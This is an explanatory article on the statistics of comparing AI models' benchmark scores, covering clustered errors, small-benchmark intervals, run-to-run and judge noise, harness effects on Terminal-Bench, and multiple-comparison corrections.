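Two equally good models may have error bars that don't overlap if the bars are too short or in the wrong place. The simple standard error treats every question as a separate random draw from the question population. The bars can therefore be too short if the questions come in related groups, or in the wrong place if the developers picked questions in a way that favours some models. They can also be too short if there are only a few dozen questions.

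The overlap rule is stricter than the paired test, which gives it some protection against false positives when the simple formula understates the standard error of the difference. At a score correlation of 0.5, the rule requires twice the gap that the paired test does, so its false positive rate stays below 5% unless the formula understates that standard error by a factor of more than 2. For independent scores, the limit is a factor of 1.4. On some benchmarks, the understatement exceeds both limits.

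### Questions that come in groups

DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or roughly 16 per passage. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the independent draws are the passages rather than the questions. Sixteen answers about one passage therefore carry less information than 16 answers about unrelated passages.

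Miller deals with this by borrowing the clustered standard error from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the model's score on question i, s̄ is its average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. A pair increases the sum if the model scored above its average on both questions or below it on both. If the answers within clusters are unrelated, the increases and decreases roughly cancel, leaving roughly the simple standard error. If the answers in each cluster are either all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as a single observation.

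Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below shows how many unrelated questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
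| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. RACE-H, a reading test, has only three or four questions per passage, so clustering matters much less.

Suppose clustering increased the standard error of the difference between two models by the same ratios, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5. The overlap rule, applied to simple error bars, would then produce false positives in about 20% of comparisons on DROP, 4% on MGSM and 0.04% on RACE-H. A paired test that ignored the clusters would produce them in 52%, 30% and 7%. The true ratios for differences may be lower, because a hard passage lowers both models' scores and that shared effect cancels out in the difference. They can also be higher if the models have different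 strengths.

Miller warns that the reading-comprehension intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for this reason. In the example with the invented models Galleon and Dreadnought, Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points on MGSM, and each score has a simple standard error of 0.9 points. An unpaired z-test gives a p-value of 0.03. With the clustered paired standard error of 1.7 points, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.7 to +6.1, so the lead is no longer significant.

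### Clusters in the worked example

When all clusters contain m questions, the formula for the clustered standard error reduces to

SE_clustered = SE × √( 1 + (m − 1) × r )

where r is the correlation between two results in the same cluster. Statisticians call the expression under the root the design effect.

Suppose the 1,000 questions that A and B answered consist of 100 groups of 10, and the differences between the two models have a within-group correlation of 0.15. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35, and its square root is 1.53.

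| | Unrelated questions | 100 groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired standard error | 1.42 points | 2.18 points |
| z | 2.81 | 1.83 |
| p-value | 0.005 | 0.067 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 1.2 to 6.8 points | −0.3 to 8.3 points |

The 1,000 questions now give about as much precision as 430 unrelated ones, and A's lead is no longer significant at the 5% level. A within-group correlation of 0.12 would have been enough to make the lead non-significant.

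The comparison depends on how correlated the differences between the two models' scores are across related questions, and readers can't work that out from the two overall scores and their error bars. If some passages are equally hard for both models, each model's results are clustered but the differences may not be. If A is better than B on science passages and worse on history passages, the differences are clustered too. Miller asks developers to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions, so that readers can at least see when clustering might be a problem.

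### Subjects as clusters

Even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala returned to the nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro and treated its 14 subjects, which average 859 questions each, as clusters. The median within-subject correlation of the differences was only 0.001, but that is enough to nearly double the variance.

Kotawala calls a pair "unresolved" if a benchmark of this size would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one. That means z is below 2.80, so an unresolved difference can still be significant at the 5% level. Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine pairs unresolved, and correcting for clusters raised that to six.

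In one of the two pairs that changed, calme-2.4-rys-78b leads Reflection-70B by 6.6 points, and clustering reduces z from about 14.8 to 2.6, which is still significant (p = 0.008). In the other, Reflection-70B leads Arcee-Blitz by 1.9 points, and clustering reduces z from 4.0 to 1.6, which is not significant (p = 0.12). The simple 95% intervals for this second pair don't overlap, but a reader who took that as proof of a general lead would have been relying on Reflection-70B's strength in particular subjects.

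A standard error estimated from only 14 equal-sized clusters is itself uncertain by about 20%, so the cut-off for z should rise from 1.96 to about 2.16. For Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, Kotawala puts the within-subject correlation between 0.003 and 0.010. The p-value would be about 0.03 at the lower end of that range and 0.19 at the upper end, so we can't tell from these data whether one model's lead over the other is significant.

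The overall count of unresolved pairs is steadier. When Kotawala randomly redrew the 14 subjects 1,000 times, the count was five in 45% of redraws and six in 55%. Leaving out one subject at a time gave six in 11 cases and five in the other three. Replacing the subjects with random clusters brought the count back to four, as expected if the subjects cause the increase. These checks show that no single subject drives the result, but they reuse the same 14 subjects, so they can't show how the models would compare on others.

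The count of unresolved pairs also depends on how the analyst clusters the questions. Splitting each subject in half gave five unresolved pairs, while grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty gave nine. The second result deserves little weight because it rests on only four clusters, which Kotawala defined by the scores of the same ten models. Subject differences seem to weaken some of these leads considerably, but 14 clusters seem too few to rely on an exact p-value.

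### Small benchmarks and scores near 0% or 100%

Expert questions are expensive, so benchmarks of advanced skills are often small. Bowyer and colleagues mention MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 problems. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Readers also have few questions to go on when they compare models on the smaller parts of a large benchmark.

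The simple interval assumes that scores are normally distributed around the true accuracy, which is a poor approximation for a small number of right-or-wrong answers. It also calculates the standard error from the observed score instead of the unknown true accuracy. If a model gets 50 out of 50 questions right, the observed p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on 50 questions about 8% of the time.

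Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It contains every possible true accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that p and not from the score. For a perfect score, the condition is

1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≥ n / (n + 1.96²). With 50 questions, the lower end is 50 / 53.84, or 92.9%. For any observed score p̂, the two ends of Wilson's interval are

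[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96.

A Bayesian credible interval is another option. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, then after S correct answers out of n the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution.

| Correct out of 50 | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
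|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 93.0% to 99.95% |
| 49 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 89.6% to 99.5% |
| 46 | 84.5% to 99.5% | 81.2% to 96.8% | 81.1% to 96.7% |

The simple intervals for 50 and 46 correct answers out of 50 don't overlap, so under the overlap rule the scores would count as different. But if both models answered the same 50 questions, their results differed on only four, and the model with the perfect score got all four right. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land on the same side. The Wilson intervals do overlap, between 92.9% and 96.8%.

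For large benchmarks, Wilson's formula and the simple formula give nearly the same interval. Model A's interval runs from 71.2% to 76.6% with Wilson's formula and from 71.3% to 76.7% with the simple one.

### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

Bowyer and colleagues tested the interval methods on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each benchmark size, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to it.

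A shortfall of that size does little harm to the overlap rule. If an interval with 92.5% coverage extends 1.78 standard errors on each side of the score, two independent scores whose intervals just touch would still have a p-value of about 0.01. The rule is at risk mostly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, where coverage can fall much further short than the average over all accuracies suggests.

For one model's score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that jointly estimates both accuracies and the correlation. For related questions, they use a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, which varies around the model's overall accuracy. In their small simulated benchmarks, Miller's clustered standard error did not give adequate coverage, and only this Bayesian model did at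 every size. This is another reason for caution with MMLU-Pro's 14 clusters, though MMLU-Pro has far more questions than any of these simulations.

The main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because they draw true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. Under that condition, an exact Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were likely to do well or badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the simple ones. Wilson's interval performed well without the advantage of matching the simulated distribution.

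Arawjo ran an independent test in 2026 for evalstats, a free software package that picks a statistical method to suit the data. He used 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%. He also drew small random samples from large sets of real benchmark results, treating the score on the full set as the true value. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Questions | Simple, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Simple, real results | Wilson, real results |
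|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The simple interval does worse on the simulated data partly because seven of the 12 accuracies are either at most 10% or at least 90%. In its worst case, it contained the true accuracy only 17% of the time, while Wilson's interval always contained it at least 90.8% of the time.

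Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models and prefers an interval by Bonett and Price. Their method adds two imaginary questions to the data, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second does, and then applies the usual paired formula. For the models with 50 and 46 correct answers, the resulting interval for the difference is −1.3 to +16.7 points, which includes zero. The unadjusted paired interval, 0.5 to 15.5 points, excludes zero and so wrongly suggests a significant difference.

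In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference at least 91.7% of the time in every scenario, compared with at least 89.0% for the Bayesian paired method. It also ran much faster, and the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. But the Bayesian method detected more real differences (24% against 20%), and its false positive rate of 2.3% was still well below 5%. Either method is a reasonable choice for a small benchmark, but the bootstrap is not, because its intervals for paired right-or-wrong data contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 questions and 89% with 100.

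A very small benchmark provides little evidence about whether two models differ, whichever formula the analyst uses. evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. The exact McNemar test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 unless the models disagree on at least six questions, and if they disagree on exactly six, all six must favour the same model. A lead of one or two questions on a 15-problem contest is therefore never significant under this test.

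### Which questions the score stands for

Better formulas still assume that the questions, or the clusters, are a random sample from a larger population. If only these 1,000 questions matter, there is no question-sampling noise, and A's 40-question lead needs no hypothesis test, as Kotawala points out. Only run-to-run noise, the variation in a model's answers when it gets the same questions again, could put that lead in doubt.

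Someone who cares about broader skill can't avoid question-sampling noise so easily, but nobody drew the questions at random either. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found the chemistry questions particularly hard for them. A model's overall score therefore depends on how much chemistry the developers chose to include. The question writers' difficulty ratings were also only weakly related to the difficulty for the models, so even careful developers may not know what mix of easy and hard questions they have produced.

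Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives shorter intervals for accuracy on the wider population than the simple average does, and it can reveal odd questions. But it explicitly assumes that the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution, and using it doesn't ensure that the questions meet that assumption.

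Some researchers think the debate about error bars distracts from the larger problem of what a benchmark score shows about a model's ability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, separates two claims that readers often confuse. The first is that a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly would do about as well on more questions produced in the same way. The second is that the model has strong reasoning ability, which would also have to show in different wording, other kinds of task and real use. Shorter confidence intervals help only with the first claim. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) similarly argues that work on confidence intervals deals mainly with the limited number of questions, while high accuracy is at best weak evidence of capability.

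This objection limits what an error bar means, but the bar is still useful. The bar for model A describes how much its score would vary if the same developers wrote another 1,000 questions by the same process. That variation is a sensible minimum for the uncertainty about any broader skill. If A's lead over B could easily disappear on new questions of the same kind, there is little reason to expect it to hold on questions of a different kind.

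The choice of population also determines whether to treat subjects as clusters. If MMLU-Pro represents more questions in the same 14 subjects and the same proportions, the subjects are fixed, and Reflection-70B's lead over Arcee-Blitz is highly significant. If it represents academic knowledge in general, the 14 subjects are a sample, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Both analyses use the same answers, so a publisher who reports a p-value should say which population it refers to.

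### Questions chosen because earlier models failed them

Some developers choose questions that existing models tend to get wrong. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, in 2025. They tested submitted questions on several leading models and generally rejected those the models could answer. This keeps a benchmark difficult, but it can make comparisons between models seriously misleading.

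In the worked example, suppose a developer keeps only the 260 questions that A got wrong. B answered 82 of these correctly. A's score is now 0%, with a Wilson interval of 0% to 1.5%, and B's is 31.5%, with an interval of 26.2% to 37.4%. The intervals are far apart, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. Yet A did better than B on the full set, and the result reversed because the developer removed every question that A answered correctly.

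In practice A would probably score slightly above zero, because a second attempt at the same questions would produce a few correct answers. The comparison would still be unfair, and adding more questions would shorten the bars but leave them in the wrong place.

Models that played no part in the selection can suffer as well, if they resemble one that did. Let two new models have the same true accuracy p as the model that the developer used as a filter. A new model whose results have a correlation of ρ with the filter's will answer a share

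p × (1 − ρ)

of the remaining questions correctly. This follows from the definition of the score correlation, because the share of all questions that both models get right is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 74%, a close relative of the filter with a correlation of 0.9 would score 7.4%, and a less similar model with a correlation of 0.5 would score 37%. The two are equally good on the original population, but on the filtered benchmark one appears to be five times as good as the other.

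Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong official answer. Suppose that 2% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and that the filter model correctly answers 90% of the others. Only a tenth of the sound questions survive, but nearly all of the faulty ones do, because the model's correct answers to them don't match the key. About 17% of the questions in the finished benchmark would then have a wrong official answer, and models would lose marks for answering them correctly.

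The scores correctly describe performance on these 260 questions, of which B solved 82 and A solved none, but they are biased as a measure of general ability. Developers could reduce this bias by naming the models they used as filters, so that readers can leave those models and their close relatives out of the comparison. They could also report scores on a random sample from the original, unfiltered set of questions.

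## Variation that the error bars leave out

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model's score can vary from run to run even when the questions stay the same. Some publishers calculate error bars from this run-to-run noise alone and leave out question-sampling noise, the uncertainty from having drawn these questions and not others. Such bars can be so short that they fail to overlap even when the models are equally good. Error bars can also leave out the effects of the prompt, the AI judge that grades the answers, and the computer that runs the test.

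### Splitting the variance

Suppose that a model has a probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly, and that these probabilities average p over the question population. The variance of its mark on a randomly drawn question is then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is question-sampling noise. It is zero if the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly, because then it doesn't matter which questions the developer chose. The second term is run-to-run noise. It is zero if the model gets the same questions right on every run, because each pᵢ is then 0 or 1.

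The left-hand side is the variance in the ordinary standard error formula, so an error bar calculated from a single run of right-or-wrong questions already covers both kinds of noise.

If a tester runs the benchmark K times and averages the scores, only the run-to-run part shrinks:

SE = √( (V_questions + V_runs / K) / n )

Miller considers a case where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V_questions is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. A second run cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

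Testers can also make a model less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. If the questions in the example are true-or-false, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run noise, but V_questions triples to 1/4 and the total stays the same. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced run-to-run noise but increased question-sampling noise, and the total hardly changed.

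The gap between two models' scores also has both question-sampling noise and run-to-run noise. A paired comparison removes much of the first but none of the second, because each model's random choices are independent of the other's.

### Why more runs can make the overlap rule worse

For one run of A and B, the paired standard error of the gap is 1.42 points. Suppose each kind of noise contributes 1.0 point, which gives about that total (√(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.41). If a tester runs both models five times, the run-to-run part falls to 1.0 / √5 = 0.45 points and the full standard error to √(1.0² + 0.45²) = 1.10 points.

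Now suppose the tester calculates each model's error bar from the variation between its five runs. Every run used the same questions, so this variation doesn't include question-sampling noise. Each model contributes half of the run-to-run variance of the gap, so its score has a standard error of 0.32 points and a 95% interval of ± 0.62 points.

If the two models average 73.0% and 71.0%, their run-only intervals are 72.4% to 73.6% and 70.4% to 71.6%. The intervals are 0.8 points apart, so a reader who follows the overlap rule would conclude that the 2-point lead is real. But the lead is only 2 / 1.10 = 1.83 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The correct 95% interval for the lead is −0.1 to 4.1 points.

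Extra runs make the problem worse, because they shrink the error bars while the question-sampling noise stays at 1.0 point. The table shows how often a reader using the overlap rule would conclude that two equally accurate models differ.

| Runs | Run-only interval for each model | Full standard error of the gap | False positive rate of the overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 0.98 points | 1.22 points | 11% |
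| 5 | ± 0.62 points | 1.10 points | 26% |
| 20 | ± 0.31 points | 1.02 points | 55% |
| 100 | ± 0.14 points | 1.00 points | 78% |

These are false positives only for claims about the wider population of questions. The models may well differ on the 1,000 questions in the benchmark, and intervals that reflect only run-to-run variation are correct for comparing the models on those questions.

Another mistake is to pool the answers. Five runs of 1,000 questions produce 5,000 answers, and a tester might put n = 5,000 into the ordinary formula. But five answers to the same question form a cluster, like several questions about one passage, and Miller warns against treating them as independent. The correct method is to average the five answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. Under the assumptions above, the three methods would give model A these error bars:

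| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between the five runs | 0.32 points | ± 0.6 points |
| 5,000 pooled answers | 0.62 points | ± 1.2 points |
| 1,000 question averages | 1.23 points | ± 2.4 points |

Pooling halves the length of the error bar. In this case the overlap rule is strict enough to compensate, and its false positive rate would be only about 2%. A paired test on the pooled answers lacks this extra strictness and would give a false positive in about 26% of comparisons.

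Someone who wants only the run-to-run noise should still calculate it from the results on individual questions. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, each answered correctly half the time. Estimates of the run-to-run variance were far less reliable when based on the five overall scores, with about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual questions.

### How large the two kinds of noise are

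Wang measured question-sampling noise and run-to-run noise for many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger of the two in a paired comparison. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem. The question-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part.

At that ratio, leaving everything but run-to-run variation out of the error bars matters little if there are few runs. The overlap rule would have a false positive rate of about 6% with five runs and 26% with 20 runs.

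On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Wang compared two models that developers had trained in different ways from the same starting point. The gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, but 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive saved versions of each model. Averaging helped this much because the variation from question sampling was only about a sixth of the variation between runs. Unrelated models would probably gain less, because they differ more in which tasks are hard for them. The public SWE-bench leaderboard can't be used to check this, because it has only one answer per task from each system.

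Wang also calculated how averaging changes the smallest score gap on HumanEval that is significant at the 5% level, for two typical models that score about 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

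Pairing and averaging work so well together because pairing removes most of the question-sampling noise and averaging removes the run-to-run noise. Either one alone leaves a large part of the noise.

With enough runs, however, a test can detect differences too small to matter. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. Many runs would make it almost certain that the models differ. Yet if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

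### Terminal-Bench's intervals

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and the leaderboard gives a margin of error with each score. Wang calls these intervals incorrect because they cover only run-to-run noise. Messing (2026) likewise reports in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that Terminal-Bench calculates the intervals from the variation between attempts at the same task.

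The Terminal-Bench team has explained its error bars only briefly. When it published its first results, the team wrote that it had averaged most agents' accuracy over multiple runs and that the error bars represented "the statistical certainty". In mid-2026, the leaderboard for version 2.1 gave a command for submissions with five attempts per task but did not explain its ± values. Snorkel AI, one of the project's supporters, describes the margins for version 2.0 as 95% confidence intervals.

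The numbers support Wang's criticism. The top entry for version 2.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 83.4% ± 2.2. Five attempts at each of 89 tasks make 445 attempts, and a 95% interval would be ± 3.5 points even if all of them were independent. The reported interval is narrower, so it must leave out the differences in difficulty between tasks.

A reader can also estimate how much variation the error bars omit. The total variance for a score of 83.4% is 0.834 × 0.166 = 0.138. If ± 2.2 is a 95% interval that covers only run-to-run noise, that noise accounts for 0.056 of the total and differences between tasks for the other 0.082. The full interval would then be about ± 6.4 points, nearly three times as wide as the published one. Part of the omitted variation would cancel if two models were compared on the same tasks.

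Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but the intervals for all 16 pairs overlapped once Messing included the other sources of error. This removes the leaderboard's evidence for those four differences, but it doesn't show that the models are equal. Messing's intervals also allow for the choice of harness, the software that connects a model to the terminal, so they are wider than necessary for comparing models in a single harness.

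Other publishers also use run-only intervals. According to Messing, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem for the reports it publishes with new models and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises readers to treat run-only intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Prompts and AI judges

When answers are too open-ended for an answer key, testers often have another AI model grade them. A different grader, or different wording in its instructions, might have produced a different score. The ordinary standard error leaves out this variation because the same grader scored every answer in the sample using the same instructions.

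Messing measured the effect on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots' answers are safe. Three AI judges each graded 141 answers eight times under every combination of five prompts and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 gradings. Messing then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the overall safety rate.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
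| Answers differ in how safe they are | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the prompt | 12.4% |
| Wording of the prompt alone | under 0.5% |
| Repeated gradings | under 0.5% |

Running the same judge again would reveal almost none of this uncertainty. Adding questions wouldn't remove the largest part of it, because a strict judge would grade the new answers strictly too. Messing's calculations suggest that using three judges and three prompts, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

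In another experiment, Messing had AI judges grade 4,676 pairs of answers from Arena and used the average over three judges and five prompts as the target. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target about as often as they should with 100 pairs, but only about 78% of the time with 2,000. The larger sample narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and prompt, which differed from the average.

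The April 2026 version of Messing's paper reports that standard errors were 40 to 60% too small in its own demonstrations, and a later version gives 53 to 70% for two of them, on safety and political ideology. These demonstrations are a few chosen applications, not a survey of typical benchmarks, but Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites the 40 to 60% range as a finding about typical evaluations. The problem was much milder on MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge. Ordinary 95% intervals there contained the true score 91 to 93% of the time.

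The range may also be a poor guide to the error in a comparison between two models. If the same judge grades both, its general strictness lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them. Bias towards one model's style would not cancel, but Messing's method doesn't measure how judges treat different models.

Estimates of prompt error depend on which prompts the analyst considers reasonable. For MMLU, Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. If Messing had kept that prompt and marked those replies wrong, prompt-related error would have made up 70% of the variance.

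### Differences in test set-up

Run-to-run noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it averages out over many runs. A difference in set-up, such as more memory or a better harness for one of the models, biases every run in the same direction. Adding runs and questions shortens the error bars but does not remove this bias, and no interval calculated from a single set-up can reveal it.

The mid-2026 leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 listed six models under two harnesses each, the model developer's own and the Terminal-Bench team's Terminus 2.

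| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 when each used its developer's harness, but 2.2 points behind in Terminus 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the older Gemini 3 Pro by 4.4 points in Google's harness but trailed it by 4.1 points in Terminus 2. The ± values don't show which order is right, because each applies to one model in one harness.

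Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor use, while the most generous level had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest level (p < 0.01).

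Giving the model up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Resources beyond that let the model solve tasks in previously impossible ways, such as by installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models start by installing such packages, which fails under a tight memory limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The limit can therefore change which model scores higher, as well as both models' scores.

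Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory, across 227 problems attempted ten times each. The company advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such leaderboards unless they know the set-ups match. That threshold seems too low for Terminal-Bench. Counting only variation between runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have margins of ± 2.2 and ± 2.0 in their developers' harnesses. These combine to ± 3.0 for the difference between their scores, before allowing for the choice of tasks.

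In response to these findings, Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to choose resource levels that don't affect the scores, and gave agents eight hours for every task. Leading models now rarely run out of time.

Faulty tasks can also shift scores without changing the error bars much. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, run in the company's own Claude Code harness, rose by 12.1 points. Someone who compared scores from the two versions could easily mistake the effect of the repairs for a difference in model ability.

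Comparisons within one version were more robust. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re tested 19 agents on both versions and found a correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings. The ranking as a whole was stable, as they say, but the same correlation would result if 12 of the 19 agents had each moved two places, so it is weak evidence that neighbouring agents kept their order.

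A tester who has results from several harnesses can treat them as a sample and estimate how much the choice of harness affects scores. Messing did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the six harnesses in the data. After allowing for harnesses that were better or worse for every model, a model's score still varied by about 3.5 points from one harness to another. The standard error of a gap measured in a single harness is then at least √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points. A reader would need to see a gap of about 10 points to be confident that the model ahead in that harness also leads on average across harnesses. A company that has already chosen its harness doesn't need to allow for this variation, but it does need scores from that harness.

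## Comparing many models and picking the best

The 5% error rate of a significance test applies to one pair of models, but a leaderboard with K models contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ranking ten models means comparing 45 pairs.

If all ten models were equally accurate and a tester compared every pair at the 5% level, about two of the 45 comparisons would give a false positive on average. The chance of at least one would be about 63%. It would be 90% if the comparisons were independent, but a model that scores low by chance tends to produce several false positives at once.

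### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The chance of at least one false positive can't be larger than the sum of the chances for each comparison, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the comparisons are independent.

Suppose A and B are two of ten models on a leaderboard, which makes 45 pairwise comparisons. Each p-value must then be at most 0.0011, which requires a z of about 3.26, so the paired z of 2.81 for A and B no longer passes. The table shows how the required gap between them grows with the number of comparisons.

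| Comparisons | Example | z required | Gap required between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two models | 1.96 | 2.8 points |
| 9 | One model against nine others | 2.77 | 3.9 points |
| 45 | All pairs of 10 models | 3.26 | 4.6 points |
| 190 | All pairs of 20 models | 3.65 | 5.2 points |
| 741 | All pairs of 39 models | 3.99 | 5.7 points |

The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the question. A company that had narrowed its choice to A and B before seeing any scores makes one comparison and needs no correction. If it already uses A and wants to know which of nine alternatives differ from it, it makes nine comparisons, and the 4-point gap just passes. But if someone scans the whole leaderboard and picks out the most striking gap, all 45 comparisons count. For this reason, Kotawala fixes the set of comparisons before looking at the p-values.

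Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and can find more differences. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With three comparisons, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. P-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040 would all pass, but only the first would pass Bonferroni's limit of 0.017.

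The looser limits still keep the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis to at most 5%. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the analyst reaches the first of them, at least m₀ hypotheses remain, counting that one, so the limit is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%.

### The overlap rule as an accidental correction

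The overlap rule is much stricter than a 5% test, so someone could defend it as a rough correction for the many comparisons on a leaderboard. If the standard errors are equal and the scores independent, 95% intervals that just touch have a p-value of 0.0056. That is low enough to meet a Bonferroni correction for up to eight comparisons, which covers every pair among four models (6 pairs) but not among five (10 pairs). The number of comparisons covered grows quickly as the correlation between the models' scores increases.

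| Correlation ρ | p-value when intervals touch | Comparisons covered | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0056 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.0014 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.00009 | 564 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 0.0000004 | about 120,000 | about 490 |

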